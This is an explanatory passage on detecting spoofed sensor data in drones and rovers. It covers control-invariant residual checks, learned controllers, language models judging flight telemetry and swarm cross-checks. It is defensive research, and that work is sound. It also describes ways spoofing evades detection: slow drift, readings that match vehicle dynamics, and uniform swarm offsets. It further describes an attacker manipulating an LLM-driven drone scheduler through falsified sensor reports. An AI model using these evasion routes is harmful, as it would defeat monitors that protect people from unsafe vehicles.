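Engineers can meter most of what crosses the boundary of a reactor or a water tank. A drone in flight exchanges momentum with the wind, and its battery's energy ends up as motion, heat and stirred air that no instrument measures. A rover pushes against ground that may be firm or slippery. The conservation laws still hold, but too many terms are unmetered for the balance to serve as a check.

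So engineers instead use the commands and the vehicle's mass and shape to predict where it should be and how it should turn, then compare the prediction with its sensor readings. This check is looser than one based on a conservation law because it also depends on the vehicle's design and control software.

### Calculating the expected motion

For a drone, the prediction starts from Newton's second law:

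mass × acceleration = thrust + weight + drag.

Each term on the right is a force with a direction. Thrust depends on the rotor speeds and the drone's tilt, and drag depends on its speed through the air. A similar equation gives the rate at which the drone turns when some rotors spin faster than others. The software combines these equations with a model of the controller and advances the prediction in small time steps:

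next state = A × (current state) + B × (command)

predicted reading = C × (current state) + D × (command).

The state is a short list of numbers that describes the motion so far, and the command is a target such as a roll angle. A, B, C and D are tables of fixed numbers for that vehicle. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, call these relations control invariants. To avoid an alarm at every gust, their software averages the squared residuals over a time window:

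accumulated error = sum of (reading − prediction)² ÷ number of readings so far.

A simpler prediction uses accelerometers instead of commands. Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres a second and its accelerometers show a steady forward acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. After t seconds it should have travelled 10t + ½t² metres, but its satellite receiver shows a greater distance.

| Time | Predicted distance | Reported distance | Residual | Accumulated error |
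|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10.5 m | 13.5 m | 3 m | 9 m² |
| 2 s | 22.0 m | 28.0 m | 6 m | 22.5 m² |
| 3 s | 34.5 m | 43.5 m | 9 m | 42 m² |
| 4 s | 48.0 m | 60.0 m | 12 m | 67.5 m² |

With a threshold of 20 m², the alarm sounds after two seconds. If only the second reading had been wrong, by the same 6 metres, the accumulated error would have been 18 m², too low to trigger the alarm. As at the pipe junction, the alarm does not show which instrument is at fault.

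The window has to be short. If the accelerometers read 0.1 metres per second squared too high, the predicted distance will be 0.8 metres too long after four seconds and 180 metres too long after a minute. This error grows with the square of time, unlike the error from a biased flow meter in a tank balance. At the end of each window, Choi and colleagues' software clears the accumulated error and starts again from the vehicle's current state.

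### The 2018 tests

Choi and colleagues tested control invariants on 11 combinations of vehicle and control software: eight with four-rotor drones, one with a six-rotor drone and two with ground rovers. Four of the vehicles were real and the rest simulated. The team recorded 20 missions for each combination and fitted the tables A to D to the data. For one drone, the fit stopped improving after about five missions. They set each threshold at the largest error accumulated over a time window in normal missions. The window for the same drone's roll angle was 2.6 seconds.

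The check raised no false alarms in 220 new missions, 20 for each combination. If the missions were independent, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.4% per mission. The check detected every attack, taking 0.2 seconds on average. In separate demonstrations, it took 0.1 seconds to detect false motion-sensor readings on a drone, 0.6 seconds to detect false satellite positions on a rover and 1.1 seconds to detect an altered control setting, which took longer to affect the drone's motion.

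These results are strong for large, sudden errors. In a test of different attack sizes, Choi and colleagues either fixed the roll angle at zero during a sharp turn or replaced it with random values, up to 36 degrees either way at the 10% setting and up to 360 degrees at the 100% setting. They simulated the attacks by changing values inside the control program, not by interfering with the sensors from outside. Two of the demonstrations on the real drone ended in a crash, although the alarm had sounded within 0.1 seconds. They left the response, such as an automatic landing or a parachute, to other work.

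The fitted model applies only to one vehicle running one control program. A model fitted to a drone running one program made substantial errors when predicting the same drone's motion under another. An operator would therefore need to refit the model after a major software change.

Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that false readings could in theory follow the vehicle's dynamics closely enough to pass. They suggest that the vehicle could regularly switch to a preset group of control settings and make a few test manoeuvres. This would work like a watermark, by checking for a response that an outsider could not predict, but they did not test it.

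### What widens the tolerance

Wind causes larger errors in a position predicted from commands than in one predicted from accelerometer readings. Suppose a gust pushes a 1.5-kilogram drone with a force of 1.5 newtons. If the controller does not correct for it, the drone will be 8 metres off its predicted position after four seconds. A tolerance wide enough to allow for such gusts would also accept a false position that is 8 metres off. Accelerometers measure the acceleration from the gust, so a prediction based on them accounts for it, but that prediction depends on the readings being correct.

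Angles are easier to predict in wind because the controller corrects them quickly. In a test by Choi and colleagues, the roll error stayed small in winds of up to 25 metres a second (storm force) and rose sharply at 30.

Extra weight has a similar effect. If the same drone picks up a 0.3-kilogram parcel, its rotors need 20% more thrust to hover. A model that still uses the old mass would predict that this thrust accelerates the drone upward at 2 metres per second squared. Choi and colleagues suggest preparing a separate model for each load and adapting the window and threshold to the conditions.

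Another option is to estimate the wind, which *Adaptive SINDy* (2026) treats as the force needed to explain motion that the known dynamics do not. In simulated wind, a controller using this estimate had a typical tracking error of 0.31 metres on a circular course, compared with 0.50 metres for a standard controller, though the standard controller's results varied widely between runs. The estimate was meant to improve control, not to detect tampering. A detector that used it could have a tighter tolerance but might mistake a false reading for wind.

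Slow deviations are hard to detect because each new residual is small, as with slow drift in agents' messages. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that residual detectors respond well to sudden jumps but raise no alarm under slow drift until it is large enough to affect the estimated state.

Sensors can also share an error. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes how false satellite positions can corrupt an aircraft's inertial reference system, which tracks motion with its own sensors but takes periodic updates from GPS. After an update, agreement between GPS and the inertial system is weak evidence that either is right.

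### Learned controllers and predictors

One approach is to train a controller to fly safely despite false sensor readings. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) trains one in two stages. In the first, a neural network received simulated sensor readings, along with which sensor was wrong and by how much, and turned them into a summary of the drone's condition. The controller learned to fly from that summary. In the second, another network learned to produce the same summary from only the last 200 time steps of sensor data, because a real drone would have no information about which sensor was wrong.

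In simulation, the drone finished within 5 metres of its goal in 88% of missions when one sensor gave false readings, and in 81% when the error built up slowly. It never crashed in either case. A controller trained only on false satellite positions succeeded in 60% of missions when the gyroscope, which measures rotation, gave false readings. When the accelerometer gave false readings too, the controller succeeded in 50% of missions and crashed in 10%.

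ARMOR makes the drone more tolerant of false data, which is different from making the data tamper-evident. If the flight goes well, the operator may never learn that a sensor was wrong. The second network also predicts the type of attack, which could serve as an alarm, but Dash and colleagues evaluated how well the drone flew, not how accurate those predictions were.

*Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) detects spoofing from the estimates a controller trained by trial and error makes of how much future reward each action will bring. The study finds that sudden changes in the pattern of these estimates can reveal slow position errors earlier than detectors that use only sensor readings.

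Other programs learn to predict the motion directly. Uncrewed Systems' *Securing GNSS with AI* describes a network that takes five seconds of motion data and predicts the next five positions. A quick first test screens each moment, and a stricter second test uses the predictions and a majority vote to reduce false alarms. The developers tested it on 30,000 flight segments, half of which had position errors of 10 to 100 metres, so the results provide little evidence about smaller errors.

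### Language models as judges of telemetry

A language model can explain an alarm in plain words, but its verdict may be less reliable than a simple rule's. *TGTV* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on recordings of real fixed-wing drone flights, 36 with a fault, such as an engine failure, and 10 without. In the best version of the language-model method, numerical software first analysed the flight and produced a numbered list of evidence, including the size of the anomaly, the sensors involved and the flight conditions. The language model, Alibaba's Qwen-plus, then had to cite this evidence for its verdict. F1 in the table combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is best.

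| Method | Faulty flights identified | F1 | Valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rules | 90.2% | 0.910 | 87.3% |
| Language model without the evidence rules | 88.4% | 0.794 | 78.2% |
| Language model that must cite evidence | 94.3% | 0.944 | 97.6% |

If the test flights had the same mix of faulty and fault-free flights as the whole set, a program that called every flight faulty would score 0.878, better than the language model without the evidence rules. Yet three specialists rated that model's explanations 3.67 out of 5 for readability, against 1.33 for the output of the numerical rules. A fluent explanation could therefore give an operator unwarranted confidence. The evidence-based version's lead over the numerical rules is small, given that the set has only 10 fault-free flights. The faults were mechanical, so the test does not cover falsified data.

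In *AIVV*, Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used language models to filter out false alarms on a simulated underwater vehicle. A neural network predicted the vehicle's heading, and when the residual exceeded a set bound, three language models voted on whether the fault was real. If they decided it was not, two more models could retune the predictor. The table shows the share of 75 runs in which the system judged the fault scenario correctly.

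| System | Hovering | Mapping in straight lines | Complex mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual bound alone | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| With the three voting models | 99% | 80% | 73% |
| With voting and retuning | 100% | 89% | 93% |

Kwon and colleagues kept the bound tight to detect gradual drift, so it also flagged noise and sharp turns and did badly on its own. But the faults they inserted were a large spike or a lasting loss of heading, so they did not test how well the models recognize a slow error.

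The result also depended on which model filled which role. When the team rotated the same five models through the roles, success fell from 100% to between 44% and 56% in three of the four new arrangements, partly because some models returned badly formatted answers. Retuning is also risky because the system accepts a retuned predictor if the alarm stops, and the alarm would also stop if the predictor had learned to treat a real fault as normal.

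Language models can also make decisions based on telemetry. Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, simulated one that decides which ground sensors a group of drones should visit to collect data. It reads each sensor's reported battery level, signal loss and backlog of data packets. Software can check the signal loss against the distance to the drones. The backlog even has a balance equation:

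new backlog = old backlog − packets collected + packets arriving.

The drones' own delivery records give the number collected. Nobody measures the arrivals, so the check can reject only changes too large for arrivals to have caused.

When a report failed a check, the software substituted the last accepted one. This almost eliminated the attacker's control of the schedule, but lost packets rose by 79% with one check and 74% with the other, compared with no defence, because the old reports no longer matched the sensors' needs. A separate rule, which corrected schedules that neglected some sensors, detected no attacks but reduced the resulting losses by 37.5%. Operators therefore need to test how the system responds to an alarm as well as whether the alarm works.

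### Evidence from outside the vehicle

An independent position measurement avoids many of these limits because it does not require predicting the wind or the load. A ground radar can locate an aircraft from its echo without relying on anything the aircraft transmits, although small, low-flying drones return weak echoes. Comparing a camera's view of the ground below with known landmarks can also give a position.

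Other vehicles can also help check a vehicle's reported location. In *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a fleet of delivery drones estimates the true location of an aircraft that broadcasts a false location, and plans routes to avoid that aircraft. The study assumes that only one aircraft broadcasts a false location and that all the others cooperate.

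Drones can also measure the distances between them by radio and compare these with their satellite positions. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, point out that the distances still match if every position is wrong by the same amount. In their simulations, a monitor that examined each drone's own motion residuals detected such errors, with a false alarm in one of ten normal runs, but it could not determine the drones' true positions.

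To place the group on a map, some of the drones need an outside reference, such as a fixed radio beacon or a camera that recognizes landmarks. Park and Yoo's software works out the group's shape from the measured distances between drones, then uses the drones that have references to position that shape on the map. When the satellite positions were wrong by about 10 metres, the software's median error in locating the other drones was 0.39 metres.

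The references also have limits. A simulated camera tracked position to about 6 centimetres when it was within roughly 4 metres of its landmarks, but the error grew quickly beyond that distance. With only three references, the error for the most distant drones rose from 14.5 metres in a group of 16 to 37.2 metres in a group of 128. When some of the references shared the same error, detection fell from 100% to as low as 17%. Two cameras that rely on the same outdated map could fail in this way, so a camera and a radio beacon would protect the group better than two cameras.
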